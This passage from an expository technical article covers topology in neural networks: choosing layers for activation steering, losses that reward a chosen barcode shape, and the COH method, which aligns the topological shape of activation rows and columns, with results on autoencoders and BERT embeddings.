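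The variant's largest gains over LayerNavigator were on one model, Qwen2.5 3B. With two layers steered, the average probability of the desired answer was 77.6% for the variant's choice of layers and 64.2% for LayerNavigator's, which was about the same as without steering. A method that tests candidate layers on labelled prompts did better overall, at 81.3% against 78.9%, but took about twice as long. *TopoSteer* may be useful when trial runs would take too long, and its success is evidence about geometric spread.

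### Training for a chosen shape

Topology can also enter the training objective. *Persistence-based topological optimization* (2026) gives the general form as

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × topological loss

where the topological loss depends on a barcode and λ sets its weight. In the four-neuron example, the loop's bar runs from the dissimilarity of D and A to that of A and C. Rewarding a longer bar would therefore push the network to make D and A more alike, or A and C less alike. Training can change the barcode only by changing distances, so a better result does not by itself show that the hole was what helped.

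Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, train the rows and columns of an activation table to have the same topological shape, without computing barcodes. In the clock example, the twelve rows form a ring but the two columns, sine and cosine, do not. If the layer had twelve neurons, each active around a different hour, the columns would form a ring too, and each neuron would have a clear meaning. Some brain cells represent an animal's heading this way.

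Their method, COH, requires activations that are never negative. For input i, it gives feature j the weight

wᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ² / Σₖ Mᵢₖ²

where M is the activation table. If cⱼ is column j and φᵢ is the weighted average of the columns, the spread of the features active on that input is

Vᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖cⱼ − φᵢ‖²

The loss penalises both this spread and the spread of the inputs that activate each feature. A second pair of terms, called covering, ensures that every input has features that describe it well and that every feature is needed to describe some inputs.

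If all these quantities are at most ε, and averaging in this way never increases distances, the Vietoris–Rips barcodes of the rows and columns differ by at most √ε in bottleneck distance. In the main experiment on images, ε was about 0.15, so the bound is 0.39 in units of the average distance between points. A densely sampled flat circle has a bar of length 1.36 in these units, more than twice the bound, so a loop like this among the inputs must be matched by a loop among the features. The condition on distances held only approximately, because one of the two averaging maps increased about 4% of the sampled distances.

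The tests of COH used autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. The data were either points on two separate circles or images of rotated digits. A feature counts as tuned if its activity is concentrated around one angle, and as pure if more than three quarters of its activity falls on one circle or digit.

| Data and measure | Plain autoencoder | Sparsity penalty | COH |
|---|---|---|---|
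| Two circles, tuned features | 43% | 52% | 100% |
| Two circles, pure features | 0% | 1% | 90% |
| Digit 6, tuned features | 44% | 63% | 100% |
| Digits 3 and 7, pure features | 6% | 9% | 45% |

The figures for the two circles come from a single run, and the others come from five or ten. Image reconstruction was about as accurate with COH as without it. For the two circles and the digit 6, only COH produced the expected loops among both the features and the inputs.

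Gaukstad and colleagues also applied COH to the word embeddings of a small BERT model with 256 features. Claude Opus 4.7 judged a feature interpretable if its ten most active words shared a category, such as years or kinship terms. On average, 88 features passed with COH, and none did when the only requirement was that activations be non-negative. COH lowered accuracy at predicting hidden words from 53.3% to 52.4% and doubled training time. The experiment did not compare COH with a sparsity penalty, so it does not show whether COH's advantage over sparsity extends to text.

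The simplest explanation for the clearer features is the loss term that favours local activity. This term directly penalises a feature for responding to inputs that are far apart, and tuning measures almost the same thing. Training with this term alone would show how much matching the shapes contributes.

The experiment with the digits 3 and 7 suggests that they may not contribute much. In some runs the digits formed separate circles, while in others they merged into one. In both cases the features responded to coherent ranges of angles and the loss was about equally low, although the number of components differed. The share of pure features therefore varied widely, with a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. Adding a sparsity penalty to COH kept the digits apart and raised the share to 92%, but made reconstruction less accurate.
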